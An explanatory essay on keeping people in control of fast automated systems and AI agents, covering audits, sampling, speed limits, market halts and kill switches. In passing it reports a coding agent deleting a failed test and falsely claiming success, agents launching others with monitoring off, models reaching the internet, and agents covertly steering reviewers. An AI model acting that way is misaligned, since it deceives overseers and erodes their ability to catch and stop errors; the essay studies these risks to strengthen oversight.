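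The manager might still prevent the next mistake, but the supplier needs a complete record of each quote, including the steel price behind it, rather than the software's own summary of its work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misreporting of success in about 2% of them. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert and then announced that it had converted the whole set, so anyone who read only the announcement would have accepted the work.

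If there are too many orders to read, the manager also needs a way to choose which to read and enough time to read those properly. Finally, the manager needs the authority and the technical means to shut the software down. A manager who finds a wrong steel price at six but has to wait until morning for an engineer has no control over the system overnight.

### How much can go wrong before someone stops it?

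A simple formula gives the loss a firm risks while nobody has yet stepped in:

exposure = bad actions per minute × loss per bad action × minutes until someone stops the system

Suppose the supplier's source of steel prices fails at 9 a.m. and every later quote is wrong. At 20 quotes an hour, with buyers accepting 30% of them, the supplier takes on six bad orders and loses $6,000 every hour. A manager who checks at 5 p.m. finds the fault after $48,000 of losses, while one who checks every hour finds it after about $6,000. The real losses would probably be higher, because underpriced quotes win more often.

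Faster software can lose the same amount of money in less time. If the supplier's program handled 2,000 quotes an hour, it could lose $600,000 between hourly checks, and the manager would have to check every 36 seconds to keep the loss to $6,000. The supplier could instead limit how fast the program acts, or have other software stop it automatically.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a faulty program. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to exchanges, but missed the eighth. That server still held an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had not used since 2003. The new code reused a signal that had once switched Power Peg on, so orders reaching the eighth server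 started it again.

Power Peg broke a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop when it had bought or sold enough shares. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares and had not retested Power Peg, so the function no longer stopped when the customer's order was filled. While handling 212 small customer orders, it made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes.

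Knight averaged about 89,000 trades a minute for 45 minutes, losing about $115 on each. A firm of its size could ignore one such loss, but together the trades lost more than $10 million a minute, although the actual loss depended on the prices at which Knight later got rid of the shares. If an employee had noticed the first bad trade and disconnected the server a minute later, Knight would still have lost about $10 million.

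Knight did have a warning early enough for a person to act on. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the order-sending system and the error "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so staff had about an hour and a half to respond before the fault cost anything. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

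Staff also lacked a reliable way to stop the program once trading began. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. This caused more orders to activate Power Peg, and the losses grew faster.

### Why an audit needs automatic limits

Knight's staff could see the firm's growing positions on a monitoring screen, but the screen generated no automatic alerts, so people had to watch it. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit. That limit was not connected to the software sending the orders, so the orders continued after the account exceeded it.

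By the end, Knight held unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both shares bought and shares sold short. At the average rate, those positions would have reached $2 million in less than a second. If software had stopped the orders there, and Knight had lost the same 7% of the positions' value, the mistake would have cost around $140,000. Its staff could then have taken the morning to find the cause.

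American rules already required limits of this kind. The SEC adopted its market access rule in 2010, partly because some brokers were letting customers send orders to exchanges under the broker's name without checking them first. The rule requires a broker to have automatic controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. The broker has to control these checks itself, review them regularly, and have its chief executive certify them every year.

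This rule does not require anyone to approve individual orders. Every broker with direct access to an exchange must have such controls, so none can legally gain speed by leaving them out. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule. The SEC found, among other failings, that Knight had no adequate check comparing the orders leaving its system with those that had entered it. Such a check could have caught 212 orders turning into millions.

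An audit always comes after some of the damage, so the limit sets the most a firm can lose before the audit. Without a limit, even an excellent auditor may find the cause of a failure only after it has ruined the company.

### What can a sample find?

Few firms can afford to read everything their software does, so the people checking it usually read a sample. If a share p of cases are bad and a reviewer reads n of them at random, the chance of seeing at least one bad case is

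1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one case in 1,000 is bad, a reviewer who reads 50 has a 4.9% chance of seeing a bad one. The table is based on a reviewer who recognizes every bad case and spends three minutes reading each case.

| Share of bad cases | Chance that 50 random cases include one | Cases to read for a 95% chance | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 64% | 149 | 7 |
| 1 in 100 | 39% | 299 | 15 |
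| 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% | 2,995 | 150 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 29,956 | 1,498 |

Reading sessions at random works well for finding common faults. The misreported successes in Zhang's study occurred about once in 50 sessions, so a company with a similar rate would probably find an example within a day. For rare faults, software has to choose which sessions people read.

Suppose 100 of 100,000 cases are bad, and a screening program flags 90 of them along with 1% of the good ones, for a total of 1,089 cases. A reviewer who reads 50 of these at random, spending no more time than before, will see about four bad cases on average and has a 99% chance of seeing at least one.

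The reviewer has not read the other 96 bad cases. If they have the same cause as the four the reviewer saw, such as a wrong steel price, fixing that cause prevents all of them from recurring. If each was a separate error, the reviewer has prevented very little. A sample is therefore much better at finding a repeated fault than at stopping individual mistakes, whereas a reviewer who approves every case has a chance to stop each one.

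The screen also missed ten bad cases, or about one in 9,900 of those it didn't flag. A reviewer who read 50 unflagged cases would find a missed one only about once in 200 attempts. Testing the screen with planted errors takes less work, but it covers only faults that somebody has thought of.

Serious faults can be very rare. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts of its models' activity and found four cybersecurity tests in which a model had reached the internet (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet*). A person reading transcripts at random would have needed to read about 254 million for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the four.

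The same outside company had built all four tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which covers the three incidents the company had reported by then, attributes the internet access to a misconfigured test environment. According to Anthropic, the earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began searching the records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Software could have searched them earlier, but nobody had a reason to look.

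### Who reads what AI companies' agents do?

AI companies now rely heavily on checks after the fact to supervise the agents that write their code and run their experiments. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, collects the companies' published figures. At Anthropic, monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week on the internal platform its staff use most. AI systems filter and summarize the flags, and people then read about 50 of the transcripts.

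Pistillo and colleagues took the number of flags from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and the number of human reviews from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's software flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, so the number of flags implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million transcripts. People therefore read no more than about one in a million. OpenAI's figures imply that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its internal coding agents' sessions went to further review. The two companies count different things, so the figures don't show which supervises its agents better.

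Approving every transcript in advance would be impractical. Even at 50 million a week and three minutes each, it would occupy 62,500 people full time. Reading only the flagged transcripts at the same pace would take 125 people, whom a company with more than 3,500 employees could presumably assign if it thought the work worthwhile. At half an hour each, which may be more realistic for a long session, it would take 1,250 people, about a third of the company.

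Most transcripts are probably harmless, so a low rate of human reading isn't alarming in itself. A more useful figure would be the share of bad cases that get past both the software and the people. The companies and Apollo have tested some of the monitoring software by planting bad actions for it to find, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what it flags. Anthropic said it had not extensively evaluated its summarizing and human review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

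American regulators already require such tests in other fields. Airport security officers see images of fictitious weapons on their X-ray screens, and medical laboratories must analyze samples whose correct results they don't know. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, among the agents' work and measuring how many get through every layer. Reviewers who suspect a test may be more careful than usual, so the test would probably overstate how many flaws they normally catch.

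Finding a problem quickly also does little good if stopping it takes hours. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring software flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began reading three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that, so 150 of the roughly 168 minutes in which the agent could have done damage came after a person had started to look. Flagging the behavior in one minute instead of 15 would have shortened that time by only about 8%. Giving the reviewer a faster way to decide and to stop the run could have shortened it far more.

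A sudden rush of flags could overwhelm the reviewers. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reading 50 a week, they would need almost two years to finish. A company would surely assign more people in an emergency, but the new reviewers would have to learn what to look for while the agents kept working.

### Are the agents waiting for permission?

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues studied work inside Anthropic in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, which the company published in October 2026. Agents that employees were using interactively worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. Yet in these sessions, the agent was waiting for a person about 80% of the time. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck.

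If waiting takes up 80% of a session, removing all of it would make the session five times as fast. But an agent can wait for a new task or an answer to a question as well as for approval, so the 80% doesn't measure the time spent waiting for approval. The person may also be doing something more valuable while the agent waits. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs much less than an idle employee, so a company may be better off leaving many agents waiting.

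Pistillo and colleagues expect waits for human approval to lead companies to remove people from the process. They argue that the remaining human steps hold a company back more as it automates the others. Suppose a job takes two hours of an agent's work and eight approvals, each with a one-hour wait. Dropping one approval cuts the job from ten hours to nine, which makes it about 11% faster. Dropping the last of the eight cuts it from three hours to two, which makes it 50% faster, so the temptation to remove an approval is greatest when only one is left.

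Competition adds to the temptation. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's expectation that an early lead could become lasting once AI models help to build their successors. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, quotes an employee in Anthropic's study who described the "eternal pressure at Anthropic to move as fast as possible". The pressure in these accounts comes from rival developers and the company's own agents. No customer or supplier is waiting for an answer in seconds, so the case supports the claim that competition can erode human approval, but not the claim that fast counterparties are responsible.

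Checking afterwards also takes people's time. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the share of employees' sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Even non-technical staff would need about half the working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees have responded partly by building tools to monitor the agents, so software again filters what people see.

People at these companies still approve the largest decisions, such as whether to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues consider this the least automated part of the work but warn that it may be automated next. They want companies to publish a list of decisions that only people may make, and to report any that an agent made anyway.

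### What the EU and the Singapore Consensus ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The category includes systems that screen job applicants or assess people applying for loans, but not ordinary software that quotes prices for steel brackets. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the requirement from August of that year to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive fields such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

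The article mostly describes a human on the loop. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for unexpected behavior, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Other articles require automatic records, which companies that use the systems must keep for at least six months. A lender could satisfy these rules without having an employee approve every loan, though other laws may give the applicant a right to human review.

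Article 14 explicitly requires prior human approval in one case. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. A wrongful arrest is hard to undo, so it makes sense to check first. Under the article, oversight of most other systems should match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, but companies have to work out what that means.

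It sets no minimum catch rate. It says people should remain aware of automation bias, but the survey of developers suggested that awareness alone may do little. A company could have a stop button, complete records and a trained reviewer, and still not know how many errors the reviewer misses.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which draws on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes a companion report on managing AI agents. Its ten principles include auditability, the ability to interrupt an agent, and human oversight.

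Under the consensus's graduated approach, companies relax approval for agents that have proved reliable, but each company decides how much proof is enough. An agent that makes an error once in 1,000 cases on average has only a 5% chance of handling about 3,000 cases without one, so a clean record of that length is reasonable evidence that the true rate is lower. A clean record of 300 cases is reasonable evidence only that the rate is below about 1%.

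A clean record is also good evidence only if the reviewers would have noticed an error. Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If reviewers caught errors at that rate, the agent would need about 22,000 apparently clean cases to provide the same evidence. Even 22,000 routine quotes for standard brackets would be weak evidence of how the agent would handle its first order with unusual credit terms.

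### Where a later check fails

The best argument for audit is that people can focus on the cases where their attention is most likely to matter. Approving hundreds of harmless actions wears people down, but a reviewer who reads 50 cases that software has chosen for their risk has reason to expect something wrong. The reviewer also sees the outcome, which may show that an action that looked sensible beforehand was a mistake.

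Checking afterwards doesn't help if the action is irreversible. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't take back a secret that an agent has emailed to a competitor. Anthropic assesses irreversible threats from its models separately from reversible ones. Its report lists measures that block an action before it takes effect, such as confining agents to a closed environment, as well as later monitoring. The bracket supplier can make the same distinction more simply by letting software send quotes that the supplier can cancel and requiring human approval for the rest.

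A company can sometimes move an action to the safer side of that line. It might hold an agent's emails for an hour before sending them, or have the agent archive a customer's records instead of deleting them. These changes do little harm when nobody needs the result immediately. But a supplier can't delay a quote if its buyer insists on a binding one within seconds, so fast counterparties can still make an audit less effective even though the audit itself causes no delay.

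Auditing is also weaker if the overseers depend on other AI systems. Suppose two monitoring programs each miss 10% of bad actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% get past both. If they miss the same actions, as two programs built on similar models might, 10% still get through. Agents may also interfere with the monitoring. Pistillo and colleagues cite cases in which OpenAI's agents launched other agents with monitoring switched off.

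The people who do the final review may not be fully independent either. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, 86% of the time people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been assigned to promote. A reviewer who reads an AI-written summary of AI-generated flags could be equally easy to steer. A company can reduce this risk by having reviewers read some original records, including some that the software did not flag.

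Checking afterwards has another gap when transactions are between companies, because each company usually has records only of its own side. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can arise between agents, beyond the reach of any single organization's controls. Either seller of the $23 million book about flies could have seen from its own records that the price was absurd, but would have needed the rival's prices to explain it. A reviewer who checked only whether the program had followed its rule would have found nothing wrong.

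## Would limiting the speed of AI agents keep people involved?

If a company's staff can't check its software fast enough, the company can slow the software down. A marketplace or a government can slow down everybody's software. But most speed limits in use today leave far too little time for a person to approve anything.

### What each kind of limit gives a manager

Suppose the bracket supplier's source of steel prices fails again while its program is sending 2,000 quotes an hour. The supplier loses $1,000 on each mistaken $2,000 order, for a total of $600,000 an hour until someone stops the program.

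| Limit | Example | Cost of the fault | What the manager gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | 20 quotes an hour | About $6,000 an hour | A flow of quotes slow enough to read |
| Spending cap | $40,000 of orders a day | At most $20,000 a day | A known maximum loss, even if nobody reads anything |
| Minimum delay | An hour before each quote goes out | Nothing, if the manager stops every quote in time | A chance to act before a quote binds the supplier |
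| Batching | All quotes go out at noon | Same as for a delay | Many quotes to compare side by side |
| Automatic halt | Stop after ten orders priced 20% below last month's average | About $10,000 | Time to find the cause |

A spending cap or an automatic halt limits the damage but doesn't involve a person in individual decisions. The other three measures can leave time for approval, but a delay or a batch only helps if few quotes are waiting. The program produces 2,000 quotes in an hour, while the manager reads 20.

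*Flow-by-Flow* expresses this as a condition for real review:

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of items that need review in a period, L the time a proper review takes, and C the reviewer time available. At three minutes a quote, a manager with an eight-hour day can review 160. The program could send 16,000 in that time, so the manager would have to leave 99% of them unread or spend just under two seconds on each.

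Even 160 may be too many. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and compares a system that asks for approval five times a day with one that asks 500 times. In the model, safety is greatest when the reviewer sees only some of the agent's actions. The paper did not test people, but the fall in refusals from about 17% to 5% after 50 prompts in Anthropic's experiment is consistent with that result. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions, a few of them dangerous. A reviewer with those refusal rates who saw all 500 would stop about 6% of the dangerous ones. If software picked out 50 actions that included half of the dangerous ones, the same reviewer would stop about 8.5% of all the dangerous actions while reading a tenth as much.

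### How exchanges slow trading down

Stock exchanges have the most experience with speed limits. IEX, a US exchange, delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds by sending it through a long coil of optical fiber. The delay protects investors whose orders follow the prices on other exchanges. When a price rises elsewhere, a fast trader known as a sniper sends IEX an order to buy at the old price. While that order is still in the coil, IEX receives the new price and updates the investor's order, so the sniper's order arrives too late. The delay doesn't protect a market maker that posts a fixed price, because its cancellation has to go through the same coil.

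Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) proposed a more thorough change, the frequent batch auction. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, treats them all as simultaneous, and executes them at a single price.

Take the market maker that lost $40 on an ordinary exchange by offering 1,000 shares at $20.01 just before news raised their value to $20.05. Suppose instead that the exchange holds an auction every 100 milliseconds, and the news comes 40 milliseconds into an interval. The market maker has 60 milliseconds to cancel, which is plenty for its software. If it fails to cancel, buyers have to compete on price:

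- Buyer A arrives first and bids $20.02 for 1,000 shares.
- Buyer B arrives 30 milliseconds later and bids $20.04 for 1,000.
- Buyer C arrives last and also bids $20.04 for 1,000.

The auction price is $20.04. B and C get 500 shares each, A gets none despite arriving first, and the market maker loses $10. A trader who is ten microseconds faster than its rivals gains from that lead only if the news arrives in a ten-microsecond window near the end of the interval, which happens one time in 10,000.

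Aquilina and colleagues expect that ending these races would cut the cost of trading immediately by 17%. They worked this out from an exchange that still traded continuously, so the figure is a prediction about batch auctions, not a result from one.

Aldridge summarizes evidence from Taiwan, where the stock exchange ran an auction every 25 seconds before shortening the interval to five seconds between 2010 and 2014. One study found that the change had mixed effects on how efficiently prices reflected information but improved market quality overall. In 2020 the exchange switched to continuous trading. Shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and their prices became more efficient, while the largest companies' prices improved only slightly. Faster traders took more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller stocks lost more. These results are evidence against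 slow auctions, but much weaker evidence about very short ones, because five seconds is 50 times as long as the interval in the example.

European evidence is harder to interpret. Several exchanges there run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading. A 2019 review by the EU's markets regulator found that 99.9% of the orders in these auctions took their price from another market. Because the auctions relied on continuous trading to set prices, their success can't show how a market would work if every exchange used auctions.

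### Enough time for software, too little for people

A three-minute review takes about half a million times as long as IEX's delay. It would last through 1,800 of the auctions in the example, and even Taiwan's old 25-second interval would end before the reviewer finished. These rules stop machines from profiting by being slightly faster than others, but software still has to post and cancel the prices.

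Batch auctions reduce the losses from being slow. A person who left an old price up would lose less because faster traders trying to exploit it would have to bid against one another. That might help a slower firm survive, but the firm still couldn't have a person approve each trade.

An exchange could make the interval between batch auctions long enough for people to take part, but prices would go out of date between auctions. In Aldridge's simulation, traders as a group were already 52% better off with continuous trading than with batch auctions, partly because batching makes even the most urgent traders wait half an interval on average. Du and Zhu, whose 2017 model Aldridge describes, found that the best interval depends on how news arrives. If news comes at random, as most news about shares does, a market should trade much more often than news arrives. Trading should follow the news schedule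 if there is one.

That result suggests a slow auction would suit steel brackets much better than shares. If the supplier's main cost changes when a steel price index comes out each morning, one auction a day loses little information and gives managers several hours to read their quotes. Markets where prices rarely change can therefore wait for people most easily, and many of them have no auction because buyers have never needed one.

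### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

Automatic halts stop a market when prices move too far. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, in what traders call the flash crash. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, reconstructed what happened in a joint report.

At 2:32 p.m., an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and passed them rapidly back and forth among themselves. Their trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

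At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise, although the selling program kept running for several more minutes. The pause interrupted the machines' reactions to one another, but it was too short for anyone to investigate the cause.

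The pause did not cover individual shares, and the worst disruption to them came afterwards. Many trading firms' systems halted automatically so that staff could work out what was going on. Each halt was a precaution, but together they removed most of the buyers. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000, and exchanges later canceled thousands of trades. Human checkpoints at separate firms can therefore make a crisis worse if the rest of the market keeps trading in the meantime.

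American regulators responded with halts that cover every exchange. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, all US stock trading normally stops for 15 minutes, and it stops again at 13%. That gives people time to read the news, call clients and change their instructions to their software before trading resumes at machine speed. Trading stopped under these rules on four days in March 2020.

Traders can also anticipate a halt. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market on two of its first four days, and regulators then suspended it. A common explanation is that investors rushed to sell before a halt could stop them, though prices might have fallen anyway. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the triggers for halts on AI agents secret so that the agents can't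 exploit them, but secrecy will also make it harder for businesses to plan for a halt.

In her June 2026 speech, Breeden asked whether AI trading needs guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" that could limit or stop trading across a whole market. She suggested exploring the idea but did not propose a rule. The Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of AI agents make them act as a herd.

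### Who would use a kill switch?

A kill switch lets a person or an authority shut a system down in an emergency. Refineries and chemical plants have used similar systems for decades. In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order that asks experts to consider a kill switch for AI alongside independent audits but does not yet require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). Five days later, Newsom named the advisers in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). Members of Congress have also proposed kill switches, and some proposals would let officials order a shutdown.

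*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) explains that different organizations control different switches. An AI company can cut off a customer's access to its model, a network operator can block an internet address, and a data center can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Someone who orders a shutdown has to know where the problem comes from, the least disruptive way to stop it, and whom to call. Stopping an agent that has escaped its owner's control may require several of these organizations to act together. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) objects that lawmakers have not made clear who would use the switch, what it would turn off, or what would justify using it.

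A kill switch puts people on the loop at most, where they can supervise an agent and intervene but don't approve each action. For example, an official who can shut down a purchasing agent has no say in the orders it has already placed.

### Which limits do AI agents face now?

Companies that sell access to AI models commonly limit how many requests a customer can make per minute. They do this mainly to share computing capacity among customers, so the limits aren't based on how fast a person reads. At 1,000 requests a minute, an agent could make 480,000 in a working day, which is 3,000 times as many as the manager could review.

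Some commercial limits are closer to human speed. When Amazon let sellers change a price every 20 minutes, a product's price could change 72 times a day, and approving all of those changes would have taken a person about three and a half hours. One person could do that for one or two products, but not for 1,000. To protect human approval, a limit has to apply to everything one reviewer is responsible for, not to each product or agent separately.

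Reid and colleagues propose a limit of this kind, which they call a reviewer capacity threshold. A company sets the largest load a reviewer can sustain, then tracks how long requests wait, how much time the reviewer spends on each, and how many planted errors the reviewer catches. If the load gets too high, the company has to slow its agents, pause the less important ones, or add reviewers, so that the agents work only as fast as people can review them. They do not report a company that has tested this.

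They also suggest a clearance period between making a deal and the deal taking effect. In their example, a company authorizes its agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then notices during the negotiation that the limit should have been $10,000. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal under the old limit. A clearance period would give the company time to cancel, provided the seller also waits before shipping.

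Delays could calm markets in which many agents react alike. Suppose one energy supplier cuts its price and thousands of shopping agents switch their owners to it overnight. The supplier can't serve them all at that price and raises it, so the agents all move to the next-cheapest company, which then raises its price too. Reid and colleagues expect a compulsory delay before each switch to dampen this cycle. But if agents can't revise a switch while it is pending, they will all switch based on an old price, which could make the swings larger.

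Xu and Zhu, who modeled buyers' agents that negotiate with many sellers at once, want buyers to limit how often they contact each seller and to wait between approaches. They also want ordinary software, not the language model, to enforce the maximum price. Contact limits could help a seller keep human review. Review stops paying for the bracket supplier once every patient buyer asks seven equally good suppliers, but it would pay again if a marketplace let buyers ask only five. However, a buyer who offers $96 in the earlier example would have an 83% chance of a deal with five sellers, down from 92% with seven.

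### Oversight layers

A speed limit gives a person time but doesn't show them what to look at. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes an oversight layer, which combines software that detects when an agent needs outside attention with an interface that lets someone step in. That person can reject an action or give the agent missing information without making it start again. The layer can also record who approved what and show which agents' actions people reject most often, which an insurer could use to set prices.

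An oversight layer reduces V in the condition for real review, compared with asking for approval of everything. Chan and colleagues warn that people will ignore flags that come too often or are hard to understand. In that case the company could let a trusted program handle the flags, which would save the reviewer's time but mean that no person reviews them.

A single company can install an oversight layer and benefit even if nobody else does, since the layer mainly catches the mistakes of the company's own agents. Chan and colleagues doubt that the market will provide as many oversight layers as society needs. They compare AI companies to social media companies, which have not given users fine control over what appears in their feeds. An AI company that earns money when its agents make purchases would have a similar reason not to let users restrict those purchases easily.

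### Who has to impose a limit for it to last?

A firm that limits only itself gives up business. Suppose the bracket supplier receives 1,000 requests a day from patient buyers but answers only the 160 its manager can review. It earns about $1,200 a day, while a rival that answers all 1,000 without review earns $6,000. If the supplier hired six more reviewers, it would earn about $7,400. If buyers are impatient, hiring doesn't help enough, and the supplier needs a limit that also binds its rivals.

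Another reason restraint by a single buyer achieves little is that sellers' attention is a shared resource. If one buyer asks for fewer quotes, other buyers' agents can use up the time this frees. Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint fails in such cases because organizations that hold back lose out to those that don't. They cite simulations in which AI agents shared a fishery or a pasture. In most rounds the agents quickly exhausted it, although a sustainable strategy was available. Human communities have managed such resources successfully with monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that rise with repeated offenses.

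A marketplace can enforce a speed limit on AI agents because it sees every request, can refuse those above the quota, and can suspend a company that keeps breaking the rule. But it competes with other marketplaces and may earn a fee on each sale, so it has reasons to set a high limit.

A regulator can impose rules on every marketplace in a country, as American regulators did with market-wide halts. Regulators have the least power in open settings, where agents deal with strangers across the internet. Reid and colleagues point out that no single operator can stop a failure that spreads through several marketplaces and identity services. No standards body has brought these operators together, and it is unclear whether the law would protect an operator that halted everyone else's business.

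### Can agents get around a limit?

A company limited to 20 requests an hour per agent can send 200 by running ten agents. Running many agents is already easy. Reid and colleagues report that researchers examining Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents. That averages 88 agents per person, so the same limit would let the average owner send 1,760 requests an hour.

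A rate limit could apply to each owner instead of each agent, so that running more agents would not raise the limit. Chan and colleagues propose linking each agent to a legal identity, which need not be public, and Reid and colleagues would also cap how many helper agents one agent can start. The technical standards for identifying agents exist, but no widely trusted organization issues identities to agents, and people who run agents on their own computers can avoid identifying them. A spending cap is harder to evade than a rate limit, because ten agents that draw on one bank account still share one budget.

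Business can also move to a venue without the limit. After the EU capped trading in "dark pools", which hide orders until they have traded, periodic auctions grew enough to prompt the regulator's 2019 review. A rule that applies to the company instead of the venue would reduce this problem. The SEC's market access rule, for example, makes each broker check its orders, whichever exchange they go to. Such a rule would still not stop a buyer from using a company abroad.

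### What if a limit blocks something urgent?

A halt on AI agents could stop a hospital's order for oxygen along with thousands of faulty orders for sneakers. Feldgoise and colleagues note that the broader a shutdown, the more disruption it can cause. A limit can slow agents down first and stop them only if that fails. Chan and colleagues suggest giving agents their own channel into each online service, separate from the one people use. In an emergency, the service could close the agents' channel while hospital staff kept placing orders by hand. This works only if some staff still know how to place orders, which is a practical reason to have people handle some of them in normal times. It also requires agents to stay in their own channel, and they may soon use ordinary websites as easily as people do.

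Speed limits could also hurt defenders in computer security. Breeden warned that companies must install security fixes quickly, because attackers can study a published fix to learn what weakness it repairs. Attackers will not wait for a compulsory delay to end. They can also run freely available AI models, which no AI company can cut off. Breeden said these models may trail the best closed ones by only four to eight months.

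A rule can exempt defensive actions that are easy to reverse, such as isolating a laptop. It can also place the limit on the system under attack. If a bank allows only five wrong passwords an hour, the limit slows a thief's software as much as a forgetful customer, even if the thief ignores the law. The fastest response is also not always the safest. Breeden's own example is the security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty update in 2024 disrupted businesses that installed it. If a company sends a fix to 1% of its computers and waits an hour, most of its machines stay exposed for that hour, but an engineer has time to stop a bad update before it reaches the rest.
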